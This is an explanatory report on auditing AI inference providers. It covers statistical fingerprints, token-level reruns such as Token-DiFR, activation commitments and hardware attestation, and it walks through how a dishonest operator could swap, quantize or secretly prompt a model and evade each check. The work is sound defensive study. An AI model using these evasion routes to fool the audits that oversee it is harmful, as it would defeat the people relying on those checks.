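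To use these habits as a fingerprint, an auditor needs reference answers from a trusted service that runs the named model, and a way to switch off the model's reasoning. It doesn't need the weights or log probabilities. With all 40 combinations of question and language, each asked about 15 times, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that its threshold can be set so that it misses 7.3% of impostors and wrongly flags 7.3% of genuine models. With 16 combinations, or 240 queries, the rate was 9.5%, and such an audit cost a few cents at most.

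An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for screening but too high for accusations. If 50 of 1,000 operators cheat, the test will catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so most of those flagged will be innocent. The rate is also optimistic for the county's purposes, because Bruckner calculated it by comparing two halves of the same model's answers. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that an impostor looked farther from it than the genuine model did fell from 97% to 88%.

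He also compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model. Ten of the pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama-3.2-3B were the furthest apart, at 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different models are typically 0.463 apart. This comparison cannot show which host has departed from the published weights, or why.

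The company Writer markets palmyra-x5 as its own proprietary model. Bruckner found that its fingerprint was only 0.141 away from that of an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Two samples from the same model are typically 0.140 apart, so the fingerprint could not distinguish palmyra-x5 from the Qwen model.

*One Token Is Enough* presents this as a statistical finding and does not allege fraud. Bruckner notified none of the companies before publication, and the paper contains no reply from Writer. He released the raw answers and invited the companies to correct him. The match is what one would expect if palmyra-x5 were built on Qwen's weights with little further training. Heavy retraining can change a fingerprint a great deal; an Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3, for example, came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. But the 165 models form 13,530 possible pairs, so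 an unusually close match is more likely to arise by chance. The fingerprint also cannot show what Writer told its customers or what any licence allowed.

### Comparing which tools a model calls

An operator's system prompt changes the wording of answers even when the weights are correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, therefore ignore the wording and record which tools a model calls. In one of their situations, the model must schedule a team meeting using one of four calendar tools that have different names but identical descriptions. No tool is better than the others, so the choice reflects tendencies learned in training. The researchers run 20 such situations 50 times each, and the 1,000 queries cost well under a dollar in total. They compare the share of each choice with the reference model's, using a form of MMD and a permutation test. The service must support tool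 calls, but the auditor needs no text or log probabilities from it.

Wang and colleagues compared 36 versions of open-weight models with one another, 630 pairs in all. Their test told every pair apart, as did the two earlier tests, by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, but the new test raised fewer false alarms. The researchers took five small models, left the weights unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. Their own test wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 cases (7%), compared with 10 (67%) for Gao and colleagues' test and 8 (53%) for Zhu and colleagues' test.

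The gap is wide, but with only 15 cases, the true rate behind the 7% could be as high as about 30%. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added the kind of instructions that agent software uses, and their test gave false alarms for two of six models.

Whether these were false alarms depends on what the operator promised. The weights were the right ones, which was all Wang and colleagues wanted to test. But a county whose contractor also promised to add no hidden instructions would want to know about the customer-service text, and the older tests would usually have alerted it. A test of tool choices would probably miss an instruction to distrust undated evidence, because that instruction gives a model no reason to prefer a different calendar tool. The county could learn more by running both kinds of test. If the wording differs from the reference copy's but the tool choices do not,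 the operator is more likely to have changed the instructions or settings than to have swapped the model. Quantization is also possible, since the tool test missed one of two 4-bit models that both older tests caught.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter. Their method passed seven, Zhu and colleagues' passed two and Gao and colleagues' only one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of hidden prompts. But for three of those five, the excess was about one token, too little for a meaningful instruction. Since nobody outside the companies knows what the nine endpoints were running, the results do not show which test was right.

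An operator can defeat this method too by sending only some of the requests to a different model. The test caught the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered 60% of the requests for GPT-4o, but not when it answered 50%.

### Subtle quantization and numerical noise

Cai and colleagues tried several other ways to detect 8-bit versions of a model. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts by their source, on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers identified the version correctly between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. Standard exams barely distinguished the versions either. On a broad knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. An operator that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a slightly low score on the temperature.

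Passing these tests does not show that a compressed model is harmless, and the same was true of the safety checks Ferrara examined. The tests measure average behaviour over broad sets of prompts, so a model could pass them all and still treat one rare kind of appeal differently.

Log probabilities give much stronger evidence where an operator reports them. If quantization lowers the probability of "sufficient" from 0.60 to 0.58, an auditor can read the change directly from the log probabilities but would need thousands of answers to detect it from text alone. Even so, the same weights can produce different figures, because processors round their results and different chips and programs do the sums in different orders. Cai and colleagues found such differences between two types of Nvidia processor and between versions of the software that runs models. Handling several customers' requests together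 may add more. The auditor must allow for this noise and will miss any change smaller than the allowance.

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software test works reliably against a determined cheat. Newer methods need fewer queries and produce fewer false alarms of some kinds, but their own results show that 8-bit versions and mixed traffic can still go undetected.

### Checking ordinary traffic after the fact

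An operator who recognises test requests can treat them differently from real users' requests. The remedy is to check requests that real users have already made instead of sending tests. If the county chooses which appeals to check only after the contractor has returned its answers, the contractor cannot give those appeals better service than the others.

The county would store every request and answer and, at the end of each month, draw 100 pairs at random. The rank-based test can use these pairs because it needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt. The other tests need repeated answers to the same prompts, which ordinary traffic rarely contains. Zhu and colleagues sent prompts specifically for testing, but the calculation would be the same for stored ones.

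The reference copy would have to produce 100 answers to each of the 100 requests. Each answer can be 30 tokens long, the length that Zhu and colleagues used, which makes 300,000 tokens a month. The auditor can cut the contractor's summaries to the same length and compare only the openings, because a model writes each token based on the text before it. If every summary opens with the same stock phrase, the auditor will need longer extracts, because the openings will be alike whichever model wrote them.

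The reference copy also has to use the contractor's prompt and sampling settings. The county's records contain only the appeal as the officer uploaded it, so the contract has to require the contractor to hand over the prompt and settings with each answer. The county should keep the records itself, because a contractor that stores them could replace the cheaper model's answers before an audit. Since the appeals contain medical and financial details, the reference copy has to run somewhere that may lawfully hold them.

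The test also needs some randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, the 100 reference answers would be nearly identical, and a tiny rounding difference could put an honest contractor's answer outside all of them. A contract that fixes the temperature at zero to make decisions more consistent would therefore make this check less reliable.

Random selection does not solve the problem of mixing. If the contractor uses the cheaper model for a tenth of all appeals, about a tenth of the sample will come from that model, and the evidence will be as weak as before. The county is more likely to detect the substitution if it draws separate samples from groups where the contractor would gain from cheating, such as appeals filed at the busiest hours or by people with rent arrears. If the contractor switches models only at the busiest hours, a sample from those hours will contain only substituted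 answers.

Testing more groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If the county tests 20 groups and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for each, an honest contractor would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The usual correction is to divide the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per group. Gao and colleagues did this when they combined results from three sets of prompts. A stricter limit requires more answers from each group, so the county should test only a few groups that it has a reason to check.

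A contractor that knows the method could still use the cheaper model only on appeals where it expects both models to write much the same thing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against an operator with full knowledge of it. Where the contractor predicted correctly, the appellants would probably lose little, but the county would still be paying for a model it did not get.

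Even when an operator clearly fails the test, the county can't tell which decisions to reopen, because the test judges a batch of answers as a whole. If an auditor could check answers individually, for instance by running the model on them again, much smaller samples would be enough. If a tenth of all answers were substituted, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one substituted answer.

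## Checking an answer by running the model again

Anyone who holds the weights can check a single answer against them. The auditor gives a reference copy of the model the same input the operator's model received, followed by the operator's answer, and checks whether the copy would have chosen each token. This is faster than generating the answer, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished text together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

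### Why an honest rerun can differ

A simpler check, running the model again on the same input and comparing the answers, fails even at temperature zero because the same model can write different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

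The cause is the same rounding that makes log probabilities differ between chips and programs. Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds a 4 to the 1,000 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A processor adds up thousands of numbers for every token, and the order also depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once, which changes from moment to moment. Some models use only a few of their parts to process each token, and in those models other customers' requests can also affect which parts are used.

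These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token then continues a different text. The auditor therefore has the reference copy predict each token from the operator's preceding tokens, rather than write its own answer, so that one disagreement does not lead to others.

He also showed that specially written software can remove much of the variation as long as the model, the software and the chip stay the same. A county could require its contractor to use such software and then demand an exact match. But the auditor would need the same chip and software as the contractor, and Karvonen and colleagues expect most real services to vary too much for an exact match.

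### Token-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference"), removes the randomness in sampling and tolerates differences caused by rounding. Sampling software computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out every random number the operator's software should have used.

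In the most common procedure, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, which can be its log probability, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number. Suppose the summary begins "The applicant's evidence is", the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.90 for "sufficient", 1.20 for "late" and −0.40 for "missing". On the reference copy, the totals are 0.39, 0.00 and −2.70, so an honest contractor's software writes "sufficient". A cheaper model that gives the words probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 produces totals of −0.30, 0.51 and −2.01, so it writes "late".

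The auditor scores each token by how far it fell short on the reference copy. If $\hat{t}$ is the token the copy would have picked and $t^*$ the one the operator returned, the score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

For "late" this is 0.39 − 0.00 = 0.39, and for "sufficient" it is zero. When an honest operator's token differs from the copy's, two totals are usually almost equal, so the token's score is close to zero.

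One token is weak evidence, because other random numbers might have led both models to the same token. The auditor averages the scores of many tokens, capping each score so that one extreme value can't dominate the average. To set the threshold, the auditor first runs the named model honestly, ideally on several chips, and records how high the average goes. The auditor then flags any operator whose average is higher than that.

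The threshold depends on which runs the auditor accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different software package, the largest scores were about as high as those from a form of 8-bit quantization that they wanted to catch. They left that package out of the honest set for their main results. If they had included it, an operator could have used the quantization without being detected. A contract should therefore name the permitted software as well as the precision.

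### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights. In most honest set-ups, the operator's token matched the auditor's at least 98% of the time. The 4-bit versions still matched 92% to 93% of the time, so most of a cheating operator's tokens will look right. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

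| Change by the operator | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache (stored intermediate results) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

An auditor who may publish an accusation needs a low false-alarm rate, which takes more tokens to achieve. With false alarms limited to 1%, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens falls from 0.999 to 0.977, and the figure for the 8-bit cache reaches 1.00 only at 10,000 tokens. With the same 1% limit, the temperature change isn't detected at any length in the table, although a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the auditor used the same chip and software as the operator. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a few thousand tokens are also enough to detect 8-bit weights, which the text-only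 tests failed to detect.

An average can hide rare changes. The researchers simulated a fault that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On the Qwen model, the average score did not detect the fault, but a version that counted only the largest gaps perfectly separated faulty output from normal output with 10,000 tokens. An auditor who suspects occasional tampering should compute both scores, which takes almost no extra computation.

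If the operator won't share its seed, the auditor can average the surprisal of the tokens instead. Detecting quantization this way takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and an operator can evade the test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprisal matched the original's. Detection by average surprisal fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

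At temperature zero the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the test doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 the researchers used this to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and compared the scores with those of their own full-precision, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Groq's score was close to that of the full-precision copy and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit copy, as the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and Deepinfra diverged more.

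At least two of those three have a plausible innocent explanation. Cerebras and Deepinfra used an older version of the Llama template, and the researchers think this accounts for much of the difference. This would fit the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, who also used an older template and found no fault with Deepinfra. Karvonen and colleagues offer no specific explanation for Hyperbolic. They treat a high score as a sign that the operator runs a different specification, which isn't necessarily worse.

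Any customer can run this kind of test today, but a dishonest operator can pass it by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero. Checking ordinary traffic at other temperatures requires the operator to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it samples. A county could avoid the problem by having the contractor process every appeal at temperature zero, but that would weaken the rank-based test.

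### Fingerprints from inside the model

An operator can also supply evidence from inside the model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. The operator treats each position and its value as a point on a graph and stores a polynomial curve through all the points, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the reference copy over the text, reads the curve at the positions where the copy's activations are largest, and checks that the curve's values match those activations within a tolerance for rounding.

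Studies disagree about how well this detects quantization. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails on small deviations. Yet when they fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens, which suggests that the weakness is in the threshold rather than the fingerprint. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a shared random matrix, and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

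A more serious limitation is that a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the named model over it once to produce a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the saving, because the operator has to run the named model anyway. But they estimate that reading a text is three to five times as efficient as writing it. If a model with 9 billion weights costs a third as much to run as one with 27 billion, the operator would pay a third of the larger model's writing cost for the answer and another fifth to a third for the reading, saving roughly 33% to 47%.

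Fingerprints are even less likely to catch an operator that wants to harm someone, because it could write a hostile summary by hand and fingerprint that. Token-DiFR would probably expose the summary, since the words would not match what the model generates with the given seed.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), a post by the company Inference.net, proposes recording log probabilities instead of activations. The record takes about 25 to 31 bytes per token, and the auditor recomputes only ten tokens per check. Singh says the method resists operators who have a cheaper model write the text, but Karvonen and colleagues list it among methods that cannot verify how an operator chose its tokens.

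### Lightening the auditor's work

All these checks require the auditor to have hardware that can run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the auditor recompute only a small sample of the operator's arithmetic. The operator runs the model and publishes a commitment to the activations of every layer. The auditor then picks some layers and some numbers within them. The operator reveals each chosen number and the inputs that produced it, with a proof that they match the commitment. The auditor recomputes the number from the public weights, allowing for a small rounding error. Because the operator commits before the auditor chooses, it can't adjust its figures to suit the choice.

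When a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights took 10.2 seconds to produce an answer, Baser and colleagues' method needed another 99 milliseconds of the operator's time and 12 milliseconds of the auditor's. The auditor needed no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models, while TOPLOC's check used 71 gigabytes of GPU memory. In the researchers' tests, their method detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83%. They designed some of the attacks to leave the last layer, the only one TOPLOC examines, almost unchanged, so the comparison favours their method. Theseus AI Labs, which employs three of the researchers, helped fund the work.

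A commitment alone does not show that the numbers came from the right model, and checking only a sample of layers can miss tampering. If the auditor always checks the layers that influence the output most, an operator who knows this can tamper with the others without being caught. In the researchers' simulation, though, only 4% of such attacks changed the output undetected. When the auditor chose layers at random, 20% of attacks went undetected, and about 11% both went undetected and changed the output. The method also depends on a one-time set-up with secret numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers could forge proofs, so no single party should run the set-up.

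Storage may also be a problem for a county that audits at the end of the month. Baser and colleagues put the intermediate numbers of the Llama model at about 33 megabytes per token. If the operator had to keep all of them until the auditor chose what to check, a 300-token summary would take up about 10 gigabytes. Recomputing the numbers later may not help, because rounding differences could keep them from matching the commitment. The method therefore suits audits that follow within minutes.

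| Method | What the operator does | Extra data per token | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Uses an agreed seed and sampling procedure | None | Runs the model once over the answer |
| TOPLOC | Adds software that records activations | About 8 bytes | Runs the model once over the answer |
| Activation-DiFR | Adds software that records activations | Under 1 byte in easy cases, up to 30 in hard ones | Runs the model once over the answer |
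| LOGIC | Records log probabilities | 25 to 31 bytes | Recomputes ten tokens |
| TensorCommitments | Commits to activations and answers the auditor's requests | 2 bytes, plus activations kept until the audit | Checks proofs and recomputes a sample, without a GPU |

Token-DiFR seems the best choice for the county. It checks the words the officer reads, works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and requires only a seed and good records from the contractor. Cryptographic proofs that need no second run would give stronger assurance but take far more computation.

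### How many answers to check

The auditor doesn't have to check every answer. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the operator has altered, and $d$ the chance that one check detects an alteration. A randomly chosen answer then exposes the operator with probability $fd$ and fails to do so with probability $1-fd$. If the checks are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-fd)^n$, so the chance of catching the operator at least once is

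$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

Suppose the contractor alters 5% of its answers and a check catches 90% of alterations. Each check then has a 4.5% chance of exposing the contractor, and 66 checks have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. If each appeal and its summary come to 5,300 tokens, the 66 checks cover about 350,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the checks would cost a dollar or two. Setting up a machine that can run the model will cost the county more than the checks.

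If the contractor alters only 0.5% of its answers, the county needs 665 checks, about ten times as many. A test that judges a whole batch would need about a hundred times as many, so checking answers one by one is much better at finding rare cheating.

The value of $d$ depends on what the contractor has changed. A 300-token summary is usually enough to detect 4-bit weights, so 0.9 is a reasonable value for that change. For subtler changes, such as an 8-bit cache, $d$ would be far lower. If $d$ were 0.1 and 5% of answers were altered, the county would need 598 checks. A contractor that uses an 8-bit cache for every answer is easier to catch if the auditor combines the tokens of many summaries into one score.

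The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest contractor has a 48% chance of at least one flag in 66 checks. The county should treat a first flag as a reason to investigate further, for instance by repeating the check on the contractor's type of chip and drawing more answers from the same week.

Above all, the formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which answers the auditor will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with the help of untrusted machines around the world, makes the same assumption. Its checkers may test a random sample of the TOPLOC records. The machines' owners don't know which records will be tested, so they have a reason to be honest every time, provided that cheating is penalized. Drawing the sample after the answers have arrived keeps it unpredictable, as long as the contractor can't influence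 the draw. The sample should also include short answers, because they give the auditor fewer tokens to check and a cheat can therefore alter them with less risk of being caught.

### What the contractor must record

To make any answer checkable later, the contractor has to record:

- the exact input tokens, including its own instructions and the template;
- every output token, including any reasoning that the model wrote before the summary;
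- the hash of the weights file;
- the seed and all sampling settings, including any presence penalty;
- the type of chip and the version of the software.

An auditor needs the model's reasoning as well as its final summary. Each token depends on all the text before it, so an auditor with only the summary would test it against the wrong context. Some operators speed up their service by having a small model propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. They would also have to record whether each proposal was accepted. Karvonen and colleagues have outlined a check for that case but have not tested it.

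The county should choose the seed and send it with each request. If the contractor chose the seed, the contractor could generate 20 summaries of the same appeal, keep the harshest and record the seed that produced it, and that summary would pass the check. The contractor should send the full record, or at least its hash, with the answer.

### Re-running one appellant's case

Spot checks protect appellants as a group much better than they protect any one of them. If the contractor alters one of a month's 1,000 appeals, 66 random checks have only about a 6% chance of exposing it. An appellant who suspects something went wrong needs a check of their own case.

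Suppose a tribunal orders a check. An independent auditor with lawful access to the file confirms that the record matches the hash the county received at the time. The auditor then compares the recorded answer with the text in the county's file to detect any edit made before the answer reached the officer. Finally, the auditor runs the reference copy of the model on the record and computes the score for each token.

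A summary written by another model or rewritten by hand will usually score far above the honest range. One summary probably isn't enough to detect an 8-bit cache. A large change to the appeal's numerical score can be detectable even though that score may be only one or two tokens long. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 8B, only about 6 honest tokens in 10,000 either fell short by more than 2 points or were ones the auditor's settings would have excluded. Such a token is strong evidence of a change if somebody already had reason to question that case, but weaker evidence if the county found it by searching through thousands of scores.

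The rerun can also expose hidden instructions. If the contractor told the model to distrust undated evidence, that instruction should appear in the recorded input, where the appellant's lawyer can read it. If the contractor left it out, the reference copy will run on a different prompt, and its choices will probably differ from the recorded answer, especially where the instruction affected the wording.

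A match shows that the recorded model, input and settings account for the answer, but the answer may still be unfair. To find out whether the instruction hurt this appellant, the auditor can have the reference copy score the appeal 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the typical score is 62 without the instruction and 41 with it, the appellant has a good argument for a new review, even though the contractor ran the model it promised.

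## Hardware that reports what it is running

An auditor who reruns an answer has to infer from the text which model produced it. Some newer processors can provide more direct evidence by recording which software they load into a trusted execution environment (TEE) and signing that record, which is then called an attestation. A TEE is a hardware-protected area meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside.

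A GPU takes its commands from an ordinary processor, so an attested service has to protect both chips. NVIDIA's protected mode works only alongside Intel or AMD processors with a matching feature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so an operator with older GPUs cannot offer it.

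### From start-up to answer

Suppose the contractor runs Qwen3.8-27B in a TEE, and the county checks the machine before sending an appeal.

The process begins with measurement. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software and folds it into a running record:

$$m_{new} = H(m_{old} \parallel H(c)).$$

Here $c$ is the piece of software, $H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ joins two strings end to end. Software that loads later can add to the record but cannot return it to an earlier value. Cai and colleagues describe a set-up in which the processor measures the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. The start-up program checks the contents of the disk, including the program that runs the model. The model-running program then checks the hash of the weights file. The processor never hashes the 54-gigabyte file, but its measurement still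 identifies the weights as long as the expected hash is part of the measured software.

Next, the processor signs the measurement. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The secret key stays in the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The county sends a fresh random number, which the processor signs together with the measurement, so the contractor can't reuse an old attestation. The GPU signs its own statement. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the processor's statement together with one from an H100 or B200 GPU.

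The county then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and the measurement against the value it expects. Someone has to compute that value by compiling the published source code and hashing it in the same way. Anyone can also compute the expected hash of an open-weight model. With a closed model, customers can confirm only that the file has not changed since the last check.

Finally, the county ties its encrypted connection to the attested machine. The program in the TEE creates a key pair and includes the hash of the public key in the signed statement. The county sends the appeal over a connection that uses this key, so only the attested program can read it or reply. Without this step, the contractor could show a genuine attestation from one machine and process the appeals on another.

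If all of this works, the evidence covers every answer instead of a sample. A contractor that alters one appeal in 1,000 will probably escape 66 random checks, but altering it inside the TEE would require different software, which would have a different measurement. Attestation also provides evidence about storage, which tests of the answers cannot, because anyone can read the published program to see whether it keeps the appeals. It does not catch accidental faults in the measured software, so a compiler fault like the one that affected Claude could make the answers wrong while the attestation remained valid.

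### Where a link can be missing

The most serious gap for the county would be a program that accepts any weights file the contractor gives it. The contractor could then run a model a third of the size, even though the signature would be genuine and the measurement would match the published build. Hidden instructions and sampling settings can also go unmeasured if the contractor's application adds them before the request enters the TEE. The county can address this by requiring the contractor to set them in the measured software, or by having the attested program sign the complete input along with the answer.

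If the county connects through a router, the attested connection runs only from the router to the operator, so the county has to trust the router to check the attestation and pass on the text unchanged. The contractor's application is also between the county and the model, so either it has to run in a TEE too, or the county's own software has to connect directly to the model.

There may also be no published build to check against. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network that uses TEEs, describes this problem at Microsoft and Google. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which handles the measurements of the customer's software. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version was built from it.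 Google signs the firmware (the lowest layer of software) of its protected machines but has not published the source.

Some customers never see the chip's own signature. *TEE engineering Part 1* explains that users of Microsoft's attestation service instead verify a signature from Microsoft stating that the TEE is running properly in its cloud. This is simpler, and customers also learn that the machine is in a Microsoft data centre, but they have to trust Microsoft's statement instead of checking the chip independently.

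An attestation can also have a valid signature when the hardware is configured insecurely. The H100 has a developer mode for analysing performance, and according to ACM Queue the attestation shows when it is on, so the county would need to check the mode as well as the signature. NVIDIA also offers a mode for machines with eight H100 or H200 GPUs that leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to gain speed. Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single H100, so the county can avoid that mode.

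The county has to run these checks with software it trusts, because the contractor controls its own website and could show a green tick there even if the checks failed.

### What protection costs, and where to buy it

The protection slows communication more than calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 machine with protection on and off. With protection on, the GPU calculated at almost full speed, but each command sent to it took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because it crossed an encrypted path. In a simplified test with about 181 commands per generation step, each step took 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands once and submitted them as a bundle, each step took 1.04 times as long.

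This explains why published figures differ so much. With a large model and well-configured software, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, where the GPUs exchange more encrypted data. Without that configuration, standard software could lose 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but university researchers have found similar ones. On a single H100 running Llama-3-8B, Cai and colleagues measured a 15.4% loss of throughput with one request at a time and 2.9% with 64. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

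The 64-request figure is the relevant one for a company that hosts models for many customers. Users would hardly notice the extra delay. In Cai and colleagues' test, the first token arrived after 79 milliseconds instead of 68. The slowdown could be greater for an operator that keeps switching between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping models was slower with protection on. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path to the GPU. At that rate, Qwen3.8-27B takes more than five seconds to load. Their figures exclude attestation and the start-up of the protected machine.

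A contractor can already rent suitable machines from Google Cloud, which offers protected virtual machines with H100 GPUs, or from Phala, a confidential-computing host that offers TEEs with GPUs. The contractor can load an open-weight model on either, but the machine's attestation does not by itself show which model is running. Somebody still has to build the program that checks the weights. Cai and colleagues built a working example for Llama-3-8B, with a page that lists the measurement, the hash of the connection key and the files needed to check them. Darkbloom, a project of Eigen Labs, runs AI models on ordinary Apple computers. It relies on the operating system to keep the owner out and has no hardware encryption of memory, so its attestations deserve less trust. A buyer should ask any "confidential" service whether its attestation covers the weights and the instructions or only the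 machine.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Companies usually buy this protection to hide their data from the owner of a computer they rent. The county has a harder problem, because the contractor it wants to check may own the computer and keep it in a locked room. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a computer can defeat the current protections of Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that this can also defeat the NVIDIA attestation that depends on those protections.

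The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers them out of scope. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, although AMD considered that flaw out of scope too. NVIDIA's white paper, which predates both 2025 statements, treats restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of a secure system.

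An attestation from a machine in the contractor's own building is therefore weak evidence that a determined contractor is running the model it claims to run. Attestation still makes the model harder to swap, because someone would have to attack the hardware rather than just edit a settings file. Such an attack is deliberate, so if an investigator proved that a contractor had forged an attestation, the contractor would struggle to blame an accident such as a faulty software update.

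#### Putting the machine in someone else's building

The main reply to the objection is to keep the suspected contractor away from the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the data centre as a disinterested third party, and argues that a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This is convincing for a large cloud company with no stake in a housing appeal, but less so for a small data centre that depends on the contractor's business. Even a large company has to guard against a bribed technician.

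The county also has to know that the machine really is in that building. An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip but not the location, so a server in a guarded data centre and one in the contractor's basement can produce the same evidence. There are several ways to add the location:

- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement.** The data centre records an identifier for each machine and signs a statement that the machine belongs to it. The identifier also appears in the machine's attestations, so a customer can compare the two. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel had published the specification but not yet the tools.
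- **Google's registry.** Flashbots, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that customers can look up a processor's identifier in a public Google registry to check whether the machine is Google's. The service works today, but only for Google's machines.
- **A second security chip.** Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, combine the processor's attestation with one from a separate chip that the cloud company has certified. The customer checks that both describe the same machine. This method can also verify the software that manages the protected machine from outside, which Intel's scheme leaves out.
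- **Witnesses.** An alliance of companies sends people to check machines in person. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a first session that covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Visiting every machine would be impractical for a large host.

None of these shows where a machine is at every moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a colluding data centre could let an approved machine leave the building. The machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the data centre updated its records. Endorsements that expire sooner would limit the damage.

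#### Withdrawing trust from a compromised machine

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and NVIDIA runs a service that reports whether its certificates are still valid. Under Intel's scheme, resetting a machine gives it a new identifier, and endorsements of the old identifier no longer apply. Phala claims its system lets anyone detect compromised or relocated hardware and revoke it immediately.

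Revocation works only after somebody has discovered the problem. If the contractor forged attestations from March to June, revoking the chip's certificate in July protects later appellants but does not correct the earlier decisions. The county would have to review every appeal since it last had good evidence that the machine was sound.

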